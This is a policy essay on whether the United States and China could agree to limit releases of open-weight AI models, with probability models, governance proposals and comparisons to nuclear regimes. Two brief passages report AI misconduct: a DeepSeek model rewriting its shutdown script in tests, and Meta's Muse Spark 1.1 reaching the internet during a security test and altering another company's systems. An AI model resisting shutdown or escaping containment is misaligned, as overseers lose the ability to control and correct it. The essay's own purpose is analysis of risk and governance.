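Nobody has measured these quantities. Commey ran a fuller version of the model with 2,048 combinations of assumptions and compared four policies. Publishing the weights with safeguards was best in 43.6 percent of the combinations, giving defenders early access before publishing in 31.3 percent, keeping the weights closed in 18.3 percent, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8 percent. With a wider range of assumptions, keeping the weights closed was best in 32.3 percent, almost as often as publishing with safeguards (33.4 percent). These percentages depend on which assumptions Commey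 chose to try, so they aren't the odds that a policy is right.

The model is about one developer's decision, but it also helps explain why two countries might want an agreement. An open release in one country supplies every group in the other, including opportunists. In the invented split, foreign releases arrive at a rate of 0.60, which would raise the opportunists' rate from zero to 0.60. An agreement that stopped those releases would lower every group's rate by 0.60.

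| Group | Chance of a substitute within a year, no agreement | Chance with an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 30% |
| Defenders | 50% | 10% |
| Opportunists | 45% | Near 0 |

One country achieves much less by withholding model weights if the other keeps publishing them. With an agreement, however, the defenders' chance falls by about 40 percentage points and the adversaries' by only about 30. Two governments that agreed to keep a model closed would need another way to equip the people who protect hospitals and power grids.

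### A head start for defenders

One way is to give defenders the model first. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. In Commey's model, early access creates a real head start only if defenders put their protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the model's public release. If defenders do this at a rate of μ, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of λ, and the period lasts τ years, the chance of success is

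μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The first part is the chance that defenders finish before adversaries if there is no time limit. The second is the chance that either side finishes within the period.

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights a little under five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Commey's baseline rates are 2.5 per year for defenders, who therefore take about five months on average, and 0.95 per year for adversaries. At these rates, defenders have about a 55 percent chance of finishing in time if the period lasts five months. If they took two years on average, the chance would be only 16 percent. Extending the period doesn't help much when adversaries are fast. With a rate of 0.5 for defenders and 4 for adversaries, the chance is about 11 percent after one year and would hardly improve even if the period never ended.

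By this standard, the more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that Glasswing's participants found are only a start. A vulnerability remains dangerous until the people who run the software install a fix, and the count doesn't show how many had installed one by the end of August. In July, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks and ranks vulnerabilities found with AI and passes them to defenders. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures on how quickly anyone repaired the flaws.

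A rival will also care who gets early access. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Anthropic gave organizations it considered trustworthy early access to Mythos. Beijing could see this program, Glasswing, as a few months in which American institutions repaired their systems while Chinese banks stayed exposed. But some of the benefit crosses borders, because Mythos found old flaws in OpenBSD, a free operating system, and fixing them protects Chinese users too.

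Washington could go further by promising to send serious findings to Chinese defenders on the same day as to American ones. This would signal good intent, because a government that wanted to use the flaws for an attack would be giving them away. But it would be a lot to ask of American intelligence agencies, and Beijing couldn't be sure the agencies had handed over everything.

### China's debate over tiers

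Chinese scholars and officials have spent much of 2026 debating which models should stay closed. At a meeting held in May by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Companies would only have to register ordinary open technology with regulators. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and core technology that affects national security would in principle stay closed. Cheung and Wang report that another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that companies may not publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone make parts of a chemical or biological weapon or find vulnerabilities in computer systems.

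China's Commerce Ministry was also considering limits. It met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss the most advanced models. RANE's *China Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026), which summarizes a July 7 Reuters report, mentions possible export restrictions or licenses that might cover open-weight models.

Ten days later, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. His next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable, and he ended with a call to guard against loss of control. Some observers concluded from his support for open source that he had settled the matter, but Webster thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness and control. He is sure, however, that Beijing could stop a Chinese company from publishing a model, so its decision not to stop Kimi K3 suggests that officials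 found the risk acceptable.

Webster thinks the officials have several reasons to wait. China was already vulnerable to foreign hackers, so a better open model changes an existing problem. Chinese models also trail American ones, so any new kind of disaster will probably happen in the United States first, giving Beijing time to react. Waiting is a sensible way to manage risks to China, but it is not very reassuring to the United States.

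China's October draft export rules went further than the summer's meetings. They cover 23 AI technologies, including AI hacking tools and large models trained on sensitive national data, and companies would have to register before exporting any of them. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that, according to an account linked to state television, people abroad could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, even models subject to the controls. This is nearly the opposite of the American order in June, which cut foreigners off from hosted models. The Chinese approach fits the risk better, since nobody can control copies of a model once they have been downloaded.

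Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that officials describe the revision as routine and not aimed at any country. The same state-linked account said in October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and obtained the right to release models openly. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) adds that public comments on the draft were to close on November 15. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing isn't stopping open releases but is making clear that it can.

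### DeepSeek's release rules

On December 3, DeepSeek published its own rules for releasing model weights. It will compare each new model with the strongest open and closed models in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation of people, and loss of control. A model needs approval from the company's ethics committee before release only if it matches or beats the strongest open model in at least one area. If it reaches the level of the leading closed models, DeepSeek must also show that the model stays below the company's red lines by a margin of safety, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI, It's Just Making Its Smartest Future Models* (2026).

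DeepSeek will also test models without the filters that protect its hosted service. About a week earlier, Concordia AI, an outside evaluator, had reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script for shutting it down in 40 percent of tests without the filters and 12 percent with them.

The rules are unusually specific, but they compare a new model with what people can already download, as Reflection's tests of its Beam model do. A model that needed the committee's approval in the spring might therefore not need it by the fall. An agreement between governments could set a fixed limit instead.

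DeepSeek doesn't promise to publish its full safety analyses, so a foreign government would have to take its word for the margin of safety. Liu (2026) observes in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that it is also unclear whether a company in such a competitive business will keep a promise that only it enforces.

### The American exemption

The American government has promoted open models since its AI Action Plan of July 2025. An executive order of June 2, 2026 lets the government review powerful new models for up to 30 days before launch if their developers agree. Gioino (2026) reports in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* that the administration said in August it had finished the framework for these reviews but did not publish it. The reviews reportedly leave out open-weight models.

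MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes open models' exemption from review partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a group of smaller technology companies. The campaign opposed a different idea, restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for distillation. MacCarthy agrees that banning open models would be a mistake but thinks they should be reviewed. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. As of August, Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, which would apparently need no review because anyone could download it.

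Exempting open models from review before release is hard to defend on safety grounds. A review can include measuring what a model does without safeguards, as DeepSeek plans to do, and that is more useful to know before release than after. This answers the usual objection that reviewing an open model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards.

The US government's legal power over the release of model weights is uncertain. Cheung and Wang think it has no legal tool for controlling weights. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required licenses to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it did not cover published weights, and the government withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect. After the June order to Anthropic, Cheung and Wang's claim seems too sweeping for models still on a company's servers, but it is less clear that the same power could stop an American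 company from publishing a model. China might therefore be able to enforce a promise about release, while the US government might only be able to ask its companies to respect one.

### Notice before release

The smallest step would be to warn the other government before a powerful model comes out. The notice could give the expected release date, the results of dangerous-capability tests, and a digital fingerprint of the files. The fingerprint is a short code that anyone could use later to confirm that the company had published the version it described.

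The time between announcing a model and releasing its weights varies widely. OpenAI published the full weights of GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days after announcing it. Moonshot waited eleven days to release the weights of Kimi K3. By Commey's count, the weights of DeepSeek's R1, Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss all came out on the day the models were announced.

A rival given advance notice of a release would learn that the other government knew what its companies were about to do, and the rival's defenders would gain some time to prepare. The rival would also detect a breach at once, because the files would appear online without notice. But it would learn almost nothing about the other government's intentions, since a hostile government could give notice as easily as a benign one.

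The delay would hurt companies commercially. Open models trail closed ones on cyber tasks by four to seven months, so a 42-day wait, as in the Stockholm rules, would use up between a fifth and a third of that time. A developer in a country without the rule could publish first and take customers from a company that had to wait.

### Shared tests

Tests would be more informative than notice if they came before release and covered altered copies as well as the original. OpenAI did something like this with gpt-oss, deliberately training a copy for misuse to see how dangerous it could become. But few companies would want a foreign government examining an unreleased product, so each government would probably test its own country's models and report the results.

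Open weights make such reports easier to trust, though not in the way Loke and Casper had in mind. The rival can check a report only after release, but over time these checks give the reporting government a track record. Suppose an honest government's reports prove accurate 95 percent of the time and a dishonest one's 60 percent. After five accurate reports in a row, a rival that began with even odds should think the government about 91 percent likely to be honest. A patient government could still report truthfully on ordinary models and lie about an important one, as Kydd's work on reassurance would predict.

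The two governments could begin by testing models that are already public, such as GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss, and comparing results. Neither would reveal anything about an unreleased model, and each would learn whether the other's tests found the same dangers. They would still have to choose tests that revealed little about their own hacking.

### A common list

The most ambitious measure is a common list of dangerous capabilities, with companies in both countries barred from publishing the weights of any model that has them. The Chinese proposals already overlap a good deal. Huang's list, the October draft and DeepSeek's rules all cover hacking, and Huang's list and DeepSeek's rules both include chemical and biological weapons.

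Agreement would be easier on weapons, because few ordinary users need a model that can help make a pathogen. Hacking is much harder to separate from useful work, because finding flaws is part of writing good software. Moonshot's attempt to remove the skill from Kimi K3.1 Pro had only a modest effect. If Huang's rule covered every model that could find a vulnerability, it would probably ban the best coding models. A workable list would need a capability threshold and an agreed test for whether a model exceeds it.

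A list of which weights may be released would be much easier to verify than a promise never to possess dangerous models. Releases are public, so anyone with enough computing power could check whether a company had broken the rule. But one careless release would permanently make the capability available to everyone, even if every other company complied.

A government could also comply fully with the list while its own hackers used a closed model that had every capability on it. Of the risks described earlier, a list could reduce private harm and perhaps misreading, but would do little about deliberate attack. It might even make a rival more nervous if it looked like a way for one government to keep dangerous tools to itself.

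### The case against restriction

Some people doubt that restricting release is worthwhile. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that limits on American developers probably wouldn't stop malicious people elsewhere from getting similar models, and he questions leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies. An agreement with China would partly answer the first objection, though it would not bind developers in third countries. It would also worsen the concentration of powerful systems in a few companies.

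MacCarthy thinks governments could at least make banned models harder to find. Most people download weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and those businesses have to obey American law. Making the models harder to find would deter opportunists, the group that withholding weights delays most. It would do less to stop a criminal group that already had a copy and ran it abroad.

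Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restrictions can hide risk instead of reducing it, because users who can't download an approved model may turn to illicit copies or less careful providers. Closed models can also be tampered with. In an experiment Gomes cites, researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to undermine models' safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. That weakens the case for treating closed models as safe, though OpenAI can close an abusive customer's account.

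The strongest objection is that without open weights, most countries would have to rent a leading model from a foreign company that could cut them off, because they can't train their own. According to Gomes, only 39 countries host public cloud centers, and the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power. The 18 days without Fable 5 showed that access could end overnight. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University warned in August that Beijing could also suddenly stop updates to the Chinese models that businesses are built on, according to Gioino. Those businesses would still have the version they had already downloaded.

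China has the same worry about American models. Chinese ministries, banks and armed forces can run an open model offline on secret data, and no foreign company can switch it off. Cheung and Wang say this is partly why Beijing regards open weights as good for national security. They also quote a senior engineer at Z.ai who thinks publishing changes little, because few people have the computing power to use the largest models dangerously. Moonshot's recommendation of at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3 supports his point, but his company profits from publishing, and smaller models such as GLM-5.3 need far fewer chips.

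Each government also has reason to suspect that the other's safety rules serve business interests. Chinese companies use open models to win foreign users and get around their shortage of chips, while the leading American companies earn their money by selling access to closed ones. A rule against publishing weights would therefore hurt China's industry much more than America's. American officials have considered restricting Chinese models as punishment for distillation, and MacCarthy wants to use access to the American market as leverage over Beijing. Loke and Casper warn that the temptation to weaponize safety standards is a danger to any joint framework.

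Commey explains that commercial interest biases companies both for and against releasing weights. A company that sells access profits from keeping its model closed even if this delays no attacker, while one that publishes its model gains users and influence even though other people are harmed by any misuse. Neither company's view of what is safe is a good guide for a treaty.

A limit on releasing model weights would be more credible if it also restricted companies in the country proposing it. The limit should therefore depend on what a model can do, not where it comes from, so that it would also apply to Meta or OpenAI if they published a dangerous model. Most of the burden would still fall on Chinese companies, and Beijing would have little reason to stop them from releasing their best models if the main result was more customers for Anthropic. Washington would have to offer something in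 return, such as early warning of serious software flaws or a promise not to cut off users of hosted models because of their nationality.

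## Whether two governments are enough

Even if Washington and Beijing struck such a bargain and both kept it, a company in a third country could still publish a dangerous model, and a criminal in a fourth could still run a copy of one released years earlier. The bargain might work well on the developers of leading models, because they are few and mostly work in the United States or China, but it might have hardly any effect on the people who use those models, who live all over the world.

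### Zheng Lefeng's argument

Zheng Lefeng, whose essay replies to Chan, thinks cooperation between the United States and China is necessary but "far from sufficient" to stop misuse by non-state actors. Zheng cites the example of nuclear weapons, arguing that governments kept them from terrorists partly by guarding the materials closely and partly by accepting duties to police companies, laboratories and individuals on their own territory. The major powers also agreed that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable, which left terrorists little room to operate.

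Zheng does not think governments can simply repeat this with AI, because capable models are cheap, have many innocent uses and are often beyond effective state oversight. If two countries tighten their rules, misusers can move to whichever supplier has the loosest ones, which Zheng calls "security arbitrage". Shared safeguards would address Chan's worry about switching between American and Chinese models, but a criminal could still turn to a supplier in another country.

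Zheng would therefore start with bilateral talks. The two governments would agree on red lines for the most dangerous uses, promote them in regional and global forums, and push the United Nations to clarify what every state must do to prevent misuse. Zheng opposes broad bans on sharing technology, but doesn't specify what the states' duties would be or what would happen to a state that ignored them.

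Arbitrage is also limited, because an unregulated supplier helps a criminal only if its model can do the job. Someone who wants to attack a well-defended bank gains little from a model two years behind the frontier. The danger depends on how many developers outside the agreement could publish a good enough model.

### A weakest-link calculation

Suppose ten developers each have a 30 percent chance of publishing a dangerous model in a given year, and they decide independently. The chance that none of them does is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3 percent, so the chance that at least one does is about 97 percent. A single release is enough to spread the capability, because anyone can copy the model.

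Now suppose an agreement lowers the probability to 0.05 for each developer it covers. If it covers only two, the chance of at least one release is

1 − 0.7⁸ × 0.95² ≈ 0.95.

If it covers all ten, the chance falls to 40 percent. The table gives some cases in between, and its last column drops the assumption of independence.

| Developers covered | Chance of a release, independent decisions | Chance of a release, shared cause |
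|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 50% |
| Two | 95% | 50% |
| Seven | 76% | 48% |
| Nine | 56% | 42% |
| All ten | 40% | 33% |

In the last column, all ten developers can reach the dangerous skill in half of all years, and none can in the other half. In the years when they can, a developer outside the agreement publishes with probability 0.6 and one inside it with probability 0.1, so the yearly averages are still 0.3 and 0.05.

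Real developers influence one another. The September US advisory accuses six Chinese companies of copying skills from the same few American models. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* reports that after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Washington accused it of building on American intellectual property. One release can also encourage another. Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024, but Cheung and Wang report that one of its directors, Li Zixuan, said DeepSeek's release of R1 changed the leadership's thinking. Conversely, a single order from Beijing could hold back every Chinese developer at once.

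Shared causes lower the chance of a release in any one year, because releases bunch together in the same years. But they make an incomplete agreement less useful. If the agreement covers seven of the ten developers, the chance falls only from 50 to 48 percent, because at least one of the other three will almost certainly publish once the skill is within reach.

### Who could publish a dangerous model today

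An agreement between two governments would cover far more than two developers. Since 2025, the strongest open-weight models have consistently come from Chinese laboratories, according to a July 2026 analysis by the Atlantic Council. It lists Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba. Alibaba had just previewed a model with 2.4 trillion parameters and said it would publish the weights.

American companies such as OpenAI and Meta have published weights too. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States needed more open models to counter China's, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). France's Mistral is the best-known developer of large open models outside the two countries.

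A rough model of the field has six Chinese developers, three American and one French. If the agreement fully restrains the nine Chinese and American developers, the chance of a dangerous release is 56 percent, closer to the 40 percent for full coverage than to the 95 percent for coverage of two developers. But Washington might only be able to ask its companies to comply. If that lowered each American company's probability of a dangerous release to 0.15 instead of 0.05, the overall chance would be 68 percent, about halfway between 40 and 95 percent.

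The same figures support Zheng's view that US-Chinese cooperation is necessary. An agreement among every country except those two would cover only the French developer and leave the chance at 96 percent.

Even an incomplete agreement would delay the first dangerous release. If the probabilities stayed the same from year to year, the average wait would be about one year with no agreement, 1.8 years with nine developers covered and 2.5 years with all ten. In Commey's baseline, defenders take about five months on average to put protections in place, so the nine extra months from an incomplete agreement would be very valuable.

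The field may not stay this small, because a developer can start from a model that someone else has published. Building a leading model from scratch is very expensive. According to Cheung and Wang, America's four biggest technology firms together spent $350 billion or more on AI in 2025, while their Chinese rivals spent less than $40 billion. Few companies elsewhere can compete with either group. But Singapore's national AI program built a recent model on Alibaba's Qwen, and Hugging Face holds more than 100,000 other models derived from Qwen. Most are presumably harmless. However, GLM-5.3 gained its hacking skill through further training of a base model that Z.ai already had. A US-Chinese agreement on future releases would not stop a company in a third country from trying the same with weights that are already public.

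An agreement could even lead to new developers. In September, French President Emmanuel Macron told the UN General Assembly that nobody wants to be a vassal of the great powers. He proposed that countries pool money and computing to build a frontier open model together (정, 2026, *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*). If Washington and Beijing agreed to withhold their best models, other countries would have more reason to pay for such a project. An eleventh developer outside the agreement would raise the chance of a dangerous release from 56 to 69 percent.

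### What Resolution 1540 requires of every state

Limiting new releases would not stop people who already have a dangerous model. That depends on the police and courts of whichever country they work in, or of the country where they rent machines. Gomes counts 39 countries with public cloud centers, so a criminal shut out by both the United States and China could still rent machines in many others.

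In April 2004, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 to try to close such gaps for weapons of mass destruction. The vote came soon after the exposure of a network through which the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology. The Council acted under the part of the UN Charter that lets it bind every member, whereas a treaty binds only the states that join it.

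The resolution forbids states from supporting any non-state actor that tries to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means of delivering them. Each state must pass and enforce laws against private people making, acquiring or using such weapons, and against helping or financing them. It must also keep track of sensitive materials, guard them, and control what crosses its borders.

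Each state had six months to send a first report to a committee made up of the Council's members. The committee cannot inspect a country or impose sanctions. Its experts record each state's laws and other measures in a checklist, which makes gaps easier to see. The committee also puts states that want help in touch with governments and organizations that can provide it.

In April 2006, about eighteen months after the deadline, roughly a third of UN members had still not submitted a report. By 2022, more than 180 of the 193 members had reported at least once. Passing and enforcing the laws has proved harder than reporting, and the committee's reviews have found many gaps, particularly in controls on biological materials. The checklist relies heavily on what governments publish or report about themselves, so it is better evidence that laws exist than that they are enforced.

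Part of this system already applies to AI misuse. Someone who uses a model to make a biological weapon breaks the laws that Resolution 1540 requires states to pass, because those laws ban the weapon whatever tools were used to make it. The resolution doesn't cover computer attacks, but a similar rule could require every state to prosecute people who use AI to attack hospitals or power grids, shut down reported servers on its territory, and answer requests for help. Such a rule would also make a government's inaction easier to judge. A state that had never passed the necessary law, and had turned down help with writing one, would struggle to claim that it couldn't act when another government complained.

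The Security Council couldn't adopt such a rule without the consent of the two governments anyway, because the United States and China each have a veto, as do Russia, Britain and France. In 2004, some governments objected to fifteen countries making law for everyone else, and they would probably object again.

### Why controls on materials don't work for files

The duties to count and guard materials are the hardest part of Resolution 1540 to apply to AI models. Making highly enriched uranium takes a large industrial plant. Inspectors can weigh the uranium, detectors at a port may pick up its radiation, and a theft leaves the store short by the amount taken. The same uranium also can't be used in two bombs. A thief who copies a model's weights, however, leaves the original in place, can send the copy abroad over an ordinary internet connection, and can make a thousand more at almost no cost.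 Guarding the weights can work only until a developer publishes them.

The chips that train the models are much more like uranium. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an agreement under which a state could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Each chip would have its own number in a registry, and auditors would check at random that chips were where their owners said. Owners of large data centers would also report how they used the chips.

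Belfield argues that this could work because few companies make the necessary equipment. Each product controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a set of governments that coordinate their nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Large training runs are also hard to hide because they use so much power. Belfield estimates that one in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people.

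Controlling chips would help keep the number of developers small, so an agreement between two governments would still cover most of them. China would have to take part, since Z.ai trained GLM-5 entirely on Huawei's chips. Belfield also accepts that the case for chip controls is much weaker if developers learn to build leading models with less computing power or to spread the training over many sites. The controls would hardly affect people who run a finished model, because a handful of chips can hold a model such as GLM-5.3.

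### What the wider bodies offer

China's main multilateral project is the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on July 16, 2026, including Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, 10 African countries and 12 Asian ones, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). By November 9 it had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to Xinhua reporters 曹 and 孙 in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). Its functions include harmonizing technical standards and supporting open-source AI, according to the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states.

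Cheung and Wang compare the organization to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded to finance projects in developing countries before anyone else offered an alternative. The new organization mainly provides access to models rather than money. This will probably spread capability faster, and some of it will reach criminals in countries with weak policing.

The organization could still reduce misuse if it trained police and regulators as well as supplying models. Qi Haotian, also replying to Chan, points out that many developing countries are more exposed to AI-enabled crime and less able to respond, so even a small group could cause serious disruption there. Qi suggests public health as a partial model, since governments, laboratories and international organizations warn one another about outbreaks. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor whom Cheung and Wang quote, expects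 countries that adopt Chinese models to accept Chinese technical standards as well. If those standards included safeguards against misuse, the safeguards would spread too, although anyone with the weights could still remove them.

In 2025, the UN General Assembly set up an independent scientific panel to assess AI's risks and a Global Dialogue in which governments discuss rules. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, according to 정. Neither can give orders to a government or a company. The panel's assessments could be valuable to countries that can't test models themselves, but it would have to work very fast to be useful on a particular release. Z.ai, for example, published GLM-5.3's weights only about two weeks after warning of the model's hacking skills. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants the leading AI countries to share information on new risks and has called for a multilateral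 framework to manage them, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

Britain's proposal is more specific about private misuse. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The British Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in;
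- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- the public can be confident that AI does good and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

The UK AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. Because the G20 includes the United States, China and France, an agreement there would cover nearly every developer in the calculation. But the G20 works by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding.

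Britain has its own reasons for wanting a say. Burnham said that the speed and nature of a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. Investigators were still examining the attack at the end of November. If they found that the attackers had used a Chinese open-weight model on an American company's servers, Britain would have to raise the matter with Washington and Beijing separately, because the incident channel those two governments agreed in September does not include Britain.

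### Washington's refusal and the case for starting with two

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. But Washington has repeatedly rejected global rules. In June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg dismissed a global framework and promoted "innovation sovereignty", the idea that free-market economies should work together on new technology (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). On September 22, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States totally rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were about to ask the UN for oversight (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026).

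China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Beijing risks little by taking this position as long as Washington is likely to block any binding rules.

Three days after Trump's speech, the White House announced the AI dialogue and incident channel with China. The administration is evidently willing to make some AI agreements when it negotiates them directly with a rival. Washington has been willing to accept few other kinds of agreement, and this is the best practical reason to start with two governments.

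Chan gives a more general reason: American and Chinese laboratories build the vast majority of the leading models, and the two countries have the most powerful computing clusters. But even two governments may struggle to agree. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press, in the report carried by ABC News, that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible. She thought Trump and Xi could still create political space for cooperation by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries.

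The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also gives some support to starting with two governments. In August 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the treaty. Other countries negotiated changes, and governments began signing it the following year. But France and China, which already had nuclear weapons, did not join until 1992, and India and Pakistan never have. Open-weight models spread in months, so a delay of even two or three years would matter far more for AI.

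Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres objects to leaving AI to "a handful of countries". His objection is partly about fairness, which also affects whether an agreement works. France has little reason to hold back its own developer if French companies must then rent models from Americans. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised countries without nuclear weapons help with civilian nuclear energy. An agreement on model weights would probably need a similar offer, such as guaranteed access to hosted models.

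In the illustrative figures, bringing France into a US-Chinese agreement would lower the chance of a dangerous release from 56 to 40 percent. Adding fifty countries with no developer near the frontier would not change that figure, but their police may be the only ones able to catch someone already using a downloaded copy.
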